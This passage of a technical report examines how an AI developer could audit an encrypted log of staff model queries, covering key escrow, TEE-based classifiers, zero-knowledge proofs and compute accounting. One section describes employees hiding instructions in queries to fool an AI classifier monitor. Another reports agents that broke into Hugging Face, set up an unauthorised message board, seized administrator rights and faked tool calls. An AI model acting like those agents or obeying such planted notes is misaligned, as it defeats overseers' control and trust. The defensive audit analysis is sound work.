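Three custodians can still agree to open entries they shouldn't read, or someone can trick them into it. Frankle and colleagues cite the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep eavesdropping on a love interest. An executive looking for a whistleblower might similarly forge documents to convince the custodians.

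Their own subject is court orders that make technology companies hand over users' data. American judges often seal these orders, and nobody outside can tell whether agencies request only what a judge allowed. Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016. In their design, each party posts evidence of its actions to a public append-only ledger:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with at least the date on which the seal expires.
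2. The agency posts a commitment to its data request, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that it supplied only what the order and request covered.

The public can see that something happened and that the documents agree, but not whom it concerned. If even linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without showing which. Checking such a proof took at most about a third of a second. When the seal expires, anyone can demand the order and compare it with the commitment.

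Their ledger records orders, requests and responses and doesn't involve decryption, but the same steps would suit an escrowed log. An approval panel would post a commitment to each permission to open entries. Each custodian would post a matching request before using its share of the key, and the panel would publish the permission after an agreed time. If custodians opened, for instance, 212 entries in a month when the usual number was 15, staff could see the increase and ask why.

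The cryptography does not force anyone to post to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company acting together could exchange data without posting anything, and they rely on judges to ask for the missing records when the data turns up as evidence. A developer could similarly refuse to discipline anyone on the basis of logs opened without a posted record, but that would not stop custodians who wanted the text for blackmail or espionage. Keeping each key share in a security chip that requires an inclusion proof for the request would make secret openings harder, though someone who extracted the shares could get around it. The design has had little practical testing. Stephen William Smith, the federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired it, called it a "proof of concept" in comments published by MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018).

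### The case against key escrow

Security experts have opposed key escrow since the 1990s, with good reason. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues responded to American and British leaders who wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages and phones. They objected on several grounds to a mechanism almost the same as the one described here, in which software encrypts each message key a second time, to the public key of an escrow agent.

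- **One theft exposes the past.** Modern messaging software deletes each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An escrow key that opens last year's messages has to exist for as long as anyone may need them.
- **Readers can become forgers.** In authenticated encryption, the key that decrypts a message also proves that it is genuine. A third party with the key could write a false message that passes the check.
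- **The keys attract attackers.** Between 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful wiretapping function in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.
- **Complexity creates flaws.** Thousands of products and agencies would have to work together, mostly in secret, which makes testing harder.
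- **Nobody can agree on who should hold the keys.** German companies might not accept an American key holder, and a message between the United States and China might need one that suits both.

Several of these objections depend on what governments wanted. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1998), an earlier report by much the same group, lists three demands that set government access apart from a company's own needs: access without the user's knowledge, adoption everywhere, and near-immediate decryption at any hour. It says small-scale key-recovery systems are not difficult to build, and that a company might sensibly keep its backup keys in a bank safe deposit box. The 2015 report adds that many companies already escrow the keys to their employees' devices. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes a commercial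 precedent for outside key holders, a Bankers Trust product in which employees registered their keys with escrow agents chosen by their employer.

None of the three demands applies to a log of staff queries. Employees can know that the log exists and who may open it, the log covers only one company's systems, and an investigator can wait two days for an entry, which leaves time to bring three offline shares together. The lack of urgency matters most, because Abelson and colleagues say the police's need for rapid access rules out offline storage and split keys, the normal protections for such valuable secrets. The forgery problem is also smaller. A custodian who learns K(i) could encrypt a false text under it, but the tree already contains the original ciphertext, so the replacement would have no valid inclusion proof.

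Past entries are still at risk, because the log must stay readable to be useful. The developer can limit the damage by switching to a new escrow key each month, so that three stolen shares expose about six billion entries instead of the whole log. The log is still a tempting target, so no country should be able to obtain shares from three of the five custodians.

How serious these remaining objections are depends on the alternative to escrow. Messaging companies could avoid the risk by never having the keys. If an AI developer would keep the text of staff queries anyway, escrow replaces a key that its own administrators could misuse with one that no single party can use. If it would otherwise delete the text, escrow creates a new store of secrets, and the objections keep much of their force. That is a reason to keep the text of low-risk queries only briefly, or to store only commitments to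 them.

### Erasing text by destroying its key

Destroying an entry's key is one way to remove personal data from locked storage. In an escrowed log, erasing K(i) from the recorder is not enough, because custodians can still recover the key from its wrapped copy, W(i).

The developer therefore has to keep each wrapped key W(i) outside the locked store and put only its hash in the tree. Deleting every copy of W(i) then makes entry i unreadable and leaves all the proofs valid. In the main version of the searchable log, each keyword tag also contains K(i), so the developer would have to delete the entry's tags too. Erasing an entry is easier in the variant that keeps K(i) out of the tags.

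The engineer could abuse this by claiming that his forty queries contained medical details and asking for their removal. If each custodian keeps its own copy of the wrapped keys, one that doubts the claim can preserve the entries by refusing to delete its copy. But a legitimate erasure can also fail because one custodian forgot an old backup. Before agreeing to an erasure, the custodians should have someone open the entry and check the claim. If they approve it, they should add a new entry that gives the reason and the names of those who approved.

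Monthly escrow keys make routine expiry simpler. When the retention period for a month's text ends, the custodians destroy their shares of that month's key. Once three of the five have done so, the other two cannot decrypt the text, even if they kept their shares. Three custodians acting together could also destroy a month of evidence early by destroying their shares before the retention period ends.

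After an erasure, an auditor can still show that an entry existed, when the recorder made it and how long it was. She can also see any fields the developer left unencrypted, such as the sender's name. She can't tell whether the erased text described an illness or a plan to corrupt a model. The salted commitment can stay in the log because it reveals nothing once the salt is gone. A plain hash would let people keep testing guesses about the erased text. But if someone kept a copy of both the text and the salt, they could still use the commitment to prove what the entry said.

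## Auditing a log without reading all of its contents

Even when custodians are willing to open entries, someone has to decide which of 200 million entries a day to open. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anyone used a guardrail-free model without approval for offensive cyber work, which means finding or writing ways to break into computer systems. Some staff do this work legitimately, to learn how much a model could help a criminal.

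An ordinary program can answer most of this question. It can check the model field of each entry and compare the sender and date with the approvals in the log. Only checking the query's subject requires reading its text. The date check is better left to ordinary code because language models handle the order of events poorly. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that the models' accuracy dropped markedly as events got further apart and the number of rules grew.

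Suppose a day's log records 10,000 queries to models without guardrails, and 1,000 of them came from staff without valid approval for cyber work. Most of those 1,000 would be innocent, since staff also test such models on chemistry or persuasion.

The auditor can have people read entries, or have an AI classifier read them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. She can also ask the developer for a zero-knowledge proof of the answer to an audit question, or have several parties compute that answer together without any of them seeing the entries.

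| Method | What goes in | What the auditor gets | Whom or what she has to trust | Rough cost for 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Decrypted entries | The text of every entry they read | The readers' judgement and discretion | $117,000 |
| AI classifier in a TEE | Encrypted entries, and keys that only the TEE receives | A count or list of flagged entries | The chip maker and the classifier | $14 of computing |
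| Zero-knowledge proof | Entries that stay with the developer | Proof that an agreed check gave a certain result | The cryptography, its software and the classifier | At least $640 of computing |
| Split computation | Random-looking shares of each entry | The agreed result | Enough of the parties not to collude | Impractical with large models |

### Random samples and human readers

Suppose a fraction f of the entries is improper. A random entry is proper with probability 1 − f, so n random entries are all proper with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one improper entry is therefore

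P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one improper entry, readers need a random sample of n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) entries, where f is the fraction of entries that are improper. This is close to 3/f when f is small. If 1 entry in 10,000 is improper, they need 29,956 entries, or about 30,000. The same sample size is enough for a day's log or a year's, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

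An entry of 1,700 words takes about seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 30,000 of them would take 3,500 hours and cost $350,000 at $100 an hour. The formula also assumes that readers recognise every improper entry they see. If they recognise only half, they must read twice as many entries.

Sampling can catch repeated misconduct, but it will almost certainly miss a single query, and one answer containing a working attack may be all that someone needs. If a day's log of 200 million entries contains one such answer, a sample of 30,000 has a 0.015% chance of including it. People would have to read 190 million entries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

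The auditor therefore has to select entries by what the log already shows about them. Filtering by the model field narrows the search to 10,000 entries, and the approval check narrows it further to 1,000, which 15 full-time readers could read each day. Those readers would be sure to see any decisive query in that group.

People who know the selection rule can work around it, for instance by getting approval for harmless cyber work and then doing more than was approved. Readers should also sample the 9,000 entries with an approval on record. Reading 100 of these a day gives a 1.1% chance of catching any one entry, but a 36% chance of catching someone who sends forty improper queries.

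*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula to check that a company ran the AI model it advertised. If the company falsifies half of the computation, 105 random checks of each kind are enough, even if it can retry 2⁶⁴ times. If it falsifies only a tenth, 691 are needed. These samples are small because swapping in a cheaper model affects a large share of the computation, while one forbidden query affects only one log entry.

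### How a TEE proves what it runs

A classifier can read all 10,000 entries if both the developer and the auditor are confident that it will reveal only the result. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how chips support this. The chip encrypts the memory that a protected program uses, so that even an administrator with root access sees only ciphertext. Through a process called attestation, it also shows outsiders which program is inside. For a log audit, the steps would be:

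1. As the program loads, the chip hashes it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version and the random number. The chip maker has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the program she inspected.
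5. The custodians release the keys for the chosen entries to that program only.

The classifier then labels each entry, and a short ordinary program releases only the agreed result. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a similar arrangement for running safety tests on AI models when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other.

The computing needed to classify log entries is cheap. Figures in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a model computed, imply that running a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) costs about 0.14 cents. One entry and the classifier's instructions fit within that length. Classifying 10,000 entries would therefore cost about $14, and classifying a whole day's log about $280,000. TEE protection and the engineers to run it would add to both figures.

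Attestation covers only what the chip measures. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's TEE design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which identified settings outside the measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. A dishonest developer could use such a setting to make the classifier skip certain models. The measurement also describes the program only at launch, and an intruder might change the program afterwards. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) presents EVOLVE, which monitors the program as it runs and puts the input, the output and a record of any violations into the chip's signed report. If the input included the log's signed tree head, the auditor could tie each result to the log that the witnesses had signed.

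### Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring

Changing only a classifier's instructions can turn it from searching for cyberattacks to searching for employees who criticise the chief executive. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 proposal, addresses this by having the monitoring and monitored parties jointly sign a Plan that fixes what the monitoring may look for. An open-source language model inside an attested TEE carries out the Plan. The system never evaluates a question outside the Plan, and any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties.

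The protocol is mainly intended for monitoring AI companies' customers. Some customers have agreements that the AI company will retain none of their data, which makes it harder to look for misuse. The protocol lets the customer verify that monitoring stays within the agreed scope, while the company still receives the results it needs.

For a staff log, the developer and an outside auditor would both sign the Plan. It could specify the log's tree head, the checks on model and approval, the classifier's hash and exact instructions, and the form of the result. An executive could not use the classifier to find a whistleblower, nor could an auditor use it to learn about unreleased research, without the other party's signature.

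The two signatures protect the developer and the auditor from each other, but they don't protect employees. An executive and an obliging auditor could agree to search for the whistleblower, so it would make sense to require a third signature from a staff representative. The rule also lets the developer block questions. If the auditor later suspected that someone was corrupting training data, she could not search for evidence of it without the developer's consent. The first Plan should therefore cover the foreseeable kinds of misconduct, and the audit contract should let her publish any refusal by the developer to extend it.

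### Agentic Witnessing

An auditor with a fixed plan has to know in advance what to look for. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a more flexible system, in which an outside party questions an AI auditor about data that only the AI can read.

1. The data's owner hashes every file and gives the AI auditor the list of hashes. If a file changes during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
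2. The outside party's own AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time.
3. The AI auditor, a language model agent in a TEE, lists, searches and reads files through the owner's software.
4. It answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks anything else.
5. The owner and the AI auditor add each request and response to a hash chain, and both sign it. The outside party gets a signed certificate for each answer, while the detailed reasoning stays encrypted for the owner.

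The system has two modes. In local mode, a small open-weight model runs entirely inside the TEE. In remote mode, the AI auditor sends what it reads to a more capable model at an outside company, so the owner has to trust that company too. An AI developer using remote mode would have to either send its staff's queries to a competitor or use its own model, which the auditor would have no reason to trust. Local mode would suit a developer better, but Rowstron's experiments used remote mode, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They also used an emulated TEE, because the test computer's processor lacked the necessary hardware.

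Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers with public code, treating the code as private. Each audit covered five broad questions and took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. The outside party's agent sent 23 to 54 narrow questions per audit.

Two of the broad questions were mostly factual: whether the code implemented the paper, and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the results. Of the 42 answers to these questions, 37 were "yes", and Rowstron judged that the other five reflected real problems. When he gave the system the wrong paper for each codebase, all 42 answers were "no".

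The other three questions, which called for more judgement, were whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the system received, yet 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when it received the wrong one. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which is right only if the count includes the factual questions.

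Rowstron also put the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. Its answers matched all of the system's factual answers but differed on 11 of the 63 others. In one case, it found no sign of the insecure home-made cryptography that the system had reported. In another, the system had labelled a codebase complete although its source files were empty skeletons. The system and Gemini CLI both used Gemini models, so they may share mistakes that this comparison could not reveal.

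Whether a query counts as offensive cyber work is closer to the questions of judgement. A log would also be harder to search than the codebases in the test. The 10,000 entries in the example take up 100 MB, about four times as much as the largest codebase, and Rowstron suggests a limit of around 50 file requests per question. A "false" would therefore mean only that the AI auditor had found nothing in the entries it opened, and the auditor would depend on the developer's own search software to find those entries. A Merkle tree that proves search results are complete, like Crosby and Wallach's, would reduce this dependence.

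### False alarms at 200 million entries a day

Suppose a classifier is much more accurate than this and catches 99% of improper entries while wrongly flagging 0.1% of proper ones. Forty improper queries to guardrail-free models arrive in one day, all from people without approval. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)

| Entries that the classifier reads | Number | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time to read every alarm |
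|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole day's log | 200,000,000 | 40 | 200,000 | 0.02% | 23,300 hours |
| Queries to guardrail-free models | 10,000 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 6 hours |
| Those without approval | 1,000 | 40 | 1 | 98% | 5 hours |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. Almost all the alarms from the whole log are false because almost all the entries are proper. Reviewing them would take about 2,900 people a day, and each false alarm would expose an innocent employee's text. Choosing the right entries before classification therefore helps far more than a modest gain in accuracy. If the day had only one improper query, the middle group would still produce about ten false alarms and one real one, which a small team could handle.

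A person should read the flagged entry and hear the employee's explanation before an alarm counts as evidence against anyone. The review team can note common false alarms, such as a flagged lesson on password security, and propose new instructions for both sides to sign.

Missed entries are harder to notice. Readers can estimate their number by checking a random sample of the entries that the classifier passed. If they find none in a sample of 3,000, then by the sampling formula, probably no more than 1 in 1,000 of the passed entries should have been flagged, which could still be ten in every 10,000.

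### Instructions hidden in entries

An employee who knows that a classifier will read his queries can add text meant to mislead it, such as a note saying that the security team has approved the work and that automated reviewers should label it harmless. If the classifier is a language model, it may follow the note, because it receives both the log entry and its real instructions as text.

Rowstron concedes that an AI auditor cannot avoid hidden instructions, since it has to read the files that may contain them. His system instead keeps evidence of them. An owner who hides an instruction must do so before the audit begins, and signs a record showing that the AI auditor read it. The risk of exposure may deter a company that could lose contracts. It is a weaker deterrent for an employee who signs nothing, although the log would preserve the note under the employee's name.

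Open-source classifiers make this easier, because employees can run a copy privately and try different wordings until one works. Several precautions would help:

- The program should take approvals only from the approval records, never from the text of a query.
- The Plan could list several models and have the program pick one at random for each entry, so that a note has to fool all of them to be reliable.
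- The auditor could plant test entries with hidden instructions and check that the classifier still flags them.

Instructions aimed at a reviewer are suspicious in themselves, so the classifier should flag them too. Some of these flags would be false alarms, since safety researchers write such instructions as part of their work.

### Leakage through repeated questions

Rowstron points out that even yes-or-no answers could reveal a secret key if an outside party asked about it one bit at a time. He therefore proposes a limit of about 40 questions per session. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most 2 bits, so a session reveals at most about 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key.

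But if the limit resets each session, four sessions could reveal 320 bits. Some secrets are also much shorter than a key. A questioner could identify which of 5,000 employees sent a query in 13 questions by asking whether the sender's name is in the first half of the staff list, then repeating this with the half that remains. The limit should therefore cover all sessions together, and both sides should approve the questions in advance. Counts need the same controls, because an auditor who learns the number of flagged entries for the whole company and then for everyone except one person can subtract to find that person's number.

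### Trust in the chip maker

A TEE replaces trust in the developer with trust in a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Gloria Z explains that anyone who obtains a chip's secret key, or can certify a false one, could produce valid reports for any program without having the chip. The auditor would then believe that the agreed classifier had read the entries when a different program had. Researchers have also published physical attacks on TEEs, and a developer has physical control of the chips in its own data centres.

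The auditor can reduce the risk by running the classifier on a custodian's premises, or on chips from two makers and comparing the results. Both measures protect the result better than they protect the secrecy of the entries, because anyone who defeats either chip could read the entries on it. A valid report covers only one program on one machine and provides no information about queries that the developer never logged.

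*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a design that is meant to work without relying on any single digital component. The developer commits to its records and keeps the text. A verifier can later demand that a random subset of the records go into an isolated environment, which releases only a disclosure in an agreed format. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring are meant to show that the environment works properly. Zero-knowledge proofs would be used instead if they became practical.

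### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer answer the audit question without giving the entries to anyone or relying on a chip maker. Checking which model each query used and whether it had a valid approval is the easier part. The developer could prove that exactly 1,000 of the day's queries to guardrail-free models had no valid approval. The proof would involve only hashing and comparing fields, so it would take far less computation than proving what a language model computed.

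To cover the subject of the queries as well, the developer has to prove that it ran the agreed classifier correctly. Solberg's system shows roughly how such a proof works:

1. The prover rewrites the model to use whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and their results can change with the software and with the number of requests they process together.
2. It runs the model and commits to the weights and the intermediate values with Merkle trees.
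3. It hashes the commitments to get random challenges, which it therefore cannot choose. The challenges combine billions of equations into a few.
4. It reveals the values that the challenges call for, and the verifier checks the equations. If any part of the calculation was wrong, the check almost certainly fails.

Proofs have become much faster to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics chip for a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens. Each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. At this price, proofs would cost $640 a day for 10,000 entries and $12.8 million for the whole log. Proving is far slower on ordinary processors. In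 *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however, and reveal some values from the calculation. That may be acceptable for public text, but it could leak parts of a secret query. FlashProve, built by Anthropic, is zero-knowledge. Solberg reports that it handles about 111 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that speed, four or five of these chips would need a full day to prove 10,000 entries of 4,096 tokens each. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the same text.

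By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the next token the model produces, which would be enough for a classifier that answers "yes" or "no". FlashProve's published speed is for passages of 1,024 tokens, so longer entries might need splitting. It is also designed to hide a model's weights, whereas a log audit would need to hide the entries and could use a public classifier.

A valid proof shows which answer the classifier gave, but that answer may still be wrong. The proof does not make the classifier any less vulnerable to hidden instructions. Rewriting the model in whole numbers can also change its answers. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases, though its scores on two standard tests were within two percentage points of the original's. The auditor should therefore measure the error rate of the version used in the proof.

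### Computation split among several parties

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see. Suppose three custodians want to count unapproved queries without learning which entries are unapproved. Each entry has a hidden value, 1 if unapproved and 0 if approved. The recorder splits this value into three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in 01 for an unapproved query and 00 for an approved one.

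| Entry | Hidden value | Custodian A | Custodian B | Custodian C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 81 | 83 | 201 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 55 | 33 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 44 | 67 | 201 |
| Column total, last two digits | | 39 | 80 | 83 | 202 |

The custodians publish only their column totals, which add up to 202. The last two digits are 02, so two of the three queries were unapproved. Any two custodians could combine their columns without learning the value of any entry, but all three could work out every entry.

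The parties can add hidden numbers without communicating until the end, but they must exchange messages to multiply or compare them. Running a language model takes a vast number of multiplications and comparisons. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) identifies the volume of data and the need for constant interaction as the main drawbacks of such systems. *FuseFSS* (2026), a design for two servers, measures communication in gigabytes for one run over just 128 tokens. Its security proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages, so a custodian that sent false numbers could corrupt the result.

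These methods are improving. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cut the delay by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier systems that combined encryption and multi-party computation. But *SecMoE* (2026) notes that existing schemes use basic models such as BERT and GPT-2, which have far fewer parameters than the models people use in practice. A classifier of that size would be bad at determining whether an exchange about network security amounted to an attack.

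For now, split computation is better suited to counting and matching than to reading. Several AI developers could use it to publish the total number of unapproved queries across the industry without disclosing their individual figures. They could also check whether the same outside contractor appeared in more than one company's alarms, without exchanging lists of names.

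## Checking that nothing was left out of the log

Suppose the engineer bypasses the gateway and runs his forty queries on a guardrail-free model inside a compute job that has no recording software. The log receives no entries for these queries, but the hash chain is still unbroken, the witnesses still sign every tree head, and the custodians can still open any entry they choose, because these checks cover only the entries that the log received.

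Better cryptography would not reveal a query that was never logged. The log server computes the root from the entries alone, so the root is the same as if nobody had made the query, and no test of the log can detect the omission. Sequence numbers reveal a lost entry only if a program numbered it before it was lost.

Random sampling fails for the same reason. Even someone who read all 200 million of a day's entries would not find the forty queries.

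A completeness check therefore needs a second source of evidence that a query or job affects even if the recorder isn't working. This can be another capture point, such as an inference server that reports queries independently of the gateway. The evidence is stronger if the recorder's administrators can't control it. Measurements of chip and electricity use are helpful because no model can answer without using both.

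### Gaps in the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and on a copy of the main message board the agents had set up without permission.

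To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about six percentage points either way. The test could not reveal an agent that was missing from both the board and the transcripts.

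METR describes several gaps:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' isolated workspaces had reset. An unknown share of transcripts ended early.
- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available.
- Some agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services. The copy of the board did not include those messages, which METR believes were a small minority.
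- The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves and had to request it.
- Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests.

The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully edited or deleted a record, but they could not rule it out. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on machines that ran the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

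### An account of every chip-hour

Compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues expect from their third assurance level upwards, applies the idea of a second source to chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine it as a way to check treaties between states, but an auditor can do the same sum for one developer's log:

chip-hours available = recorded jobs + idle + maintenance and failures + unexplained

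| Term | How to measure it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period | Inventory staff, by leaving chips off the list |
| Recorded jobs | Add up the chip-hours in the log's job entries | A scheduler administrator, by inflating real jobs to cover hidden ones |
| Idle | Find chips with no running process and low power use | A monitoring administrator, by reporting busy chips as idle |
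| Maintenance and failures | Compare repair tickets, error reports and orders for spare parts | Data-centre staff, by listing working chips as broken |
| Unexplained | Subtract the other uses from the available hours | Anyone who can falsify one of the other terms |

A developer with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Suppose recorded jobs account for 2,040,000 of them, idle chips for 240,000, and maintenance and failures for 96,000. The remaining 24,000 chip-hours are 1% of the total, or 1,000 chips running all day.

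The servers that answer queries count as long-running jobs in this sum. Their chip-hours can balance even if some of their queries are missing from the log, so the auditor should also compare the amount of text the servers processed with the amount in the query entries.

An executive who can give orders to everyone listed in the table could make the figures balance, so the auditor needs sources that different people control.

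| Source | What it shows | Who usually controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler records | Which job had which chips, and when | Scheduler administrators | Jobs that someone starts directly on a machine |
| Power meters | Whether the machines were busy | The data-centre operator, or an auditor with her own meters | The purpose of the work |
| Network traffic | Data that entered or left a group of machines | The network team, or an auditor with her own taps | Work that stays within the group |
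| Cloud bills | Chip-hours rented from another company | The cloud provider | Chips the developer owns |
| Physical inventory | How many chips there are, and where | Whoever counts them | What the chips did |

Cloud bills are the easiest to use, because the provider has its own reason to count every chip-hour, which is the industry's standard billing unit according to Baker and colleagues. For chips that a developer owns, they suggest an electricity meter on the unit that powers each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. A hidden cable or backup generator could supply power that the meter misses, so inspectors would look for both and check whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building match the measured power.

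A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also measure the cooling system and everything else in the building. Measuring each chip separately is more precise but might require changing the design of the servers.

### A large training run and forty queries

If each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, 1,000 unexplained chips could process about 86 billion tokens a day. A log entry of the assumed size holds roughly 2,300 tokens, so those chips could handle about 37 million queries and their answers each day.

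Measured speeds can be higher. Solberg's tests of proofs for model outputs imply that a single graphics chip ran a 32-billion-parameter model at about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens a second. At that speed, the same 1,000 chips could process 157 to 191 billion tokens a day. But Solberg's chip was processing a complete text in one pass, not writing answers. A server's writing speed depends on the model and on how many requests it handles together.

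The hidden activities that an auditor might look for differ enormously in size.

| Hidden activity | Chip-hours used | Share of the developer's chip-hours in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Forty queries, at 1,000 tokens a second | 0.026 | About 1 in 94 million, over one day |
| The engineer's job on 64 chips for nine hours | 576 | 0.024%, over one day |
| A training run on 10,000 chips for 60 days | 14.4 million | 10%, over 60 days |

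Accounts accurate to within 1% would expose the large training run within days. To hide it within that margin, whoever ran it would have to spread it over 600 days. The forty queries would not show up even if the accounts were a thousand times more accurate, since the margin of error would still be 24 chip-hours a day. Compute accounting is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden training run than a small number of harmful queries. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months.

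The auditor should also add up the unexplained chip-hours over time. Random measurement errors partly cancel out over a few months, but someone who uses 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster around the clock will have used 8.8 million chip-hours by the end of a year.

To find a few missing queries, an auditor can send test queries by every route she knows and check that each one appears in the log. A few hundred tests would probably expose a recorder that missed one query in a hundred at random. They would not reveal a route she does not know about, or a recorder that an administrator has set to skip one person's queries.

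Employees can also help find omissions. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing employees to check declarations about their own work, because someone may notice that a project is missing without knowing that it broke any rule. They are unsure how well this would work against a small, loyal group that hid its work from everyone else. Interviews would not help with the engineer, who worked alone.

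### Work hidden inside a recorded job

The engineer could also hide his training job inside a larger one that has a proper entry. The chip-hours in the log would still match those used, so the auditor has to check whether the larger job needed all its hours. That is difficult because, as Baker and colleagues explain, there is no simple way to measure from outside how much a chip is computing. Depending on the task and the software, chips do anything from less than 1% to around 90% of the calculations they could do in theory.

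Their first approach is to assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can do up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. An auditor who assumes 50% utilisation would expect the run to take about 556,000 chip-hours. If an honest team managed only 40%, it would have used about 694,000, and the extra 139,000 would look suspicious. If the auditor instead assumes 40% and the team reached 50%, the team can hide 139,000 chip-hours of other work. Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation and help honest developers reach it.

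Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the chip's speed and its temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the operations would look unexplained even though nobody had hidden anything. The paper rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium.

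The auditor can also compare a job's power use or data traffic over time with the expected pattern. This could expose a job that was very different from its log entry. However, a skilled team might finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours and use the spare time for something else while imitating the declared work's usual pattern. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around these technical checks until there has been much more research and testing.

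### Training records from the chips themselves

Much of this work builds on a proposal by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, for governments that want to check whether anyone has broken rules on large training runs. It relies on records from the chips:

1. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory.
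2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. Repeating parts of the training shows whether the transcript really leads to those weights.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

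Comparing snapshots with transcripts can reveal a run that was left out of the log, because the run leaves snapshots that no transcript explains. If a hidden run used 1,000 of 100,000 chips, a random inspection of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. For the engineer's 64 chips, the chance would be 17%, and an inspected chip might not have saved a snapshot during the nine hours he used it.

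Shavit presents the system as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features the system needs.

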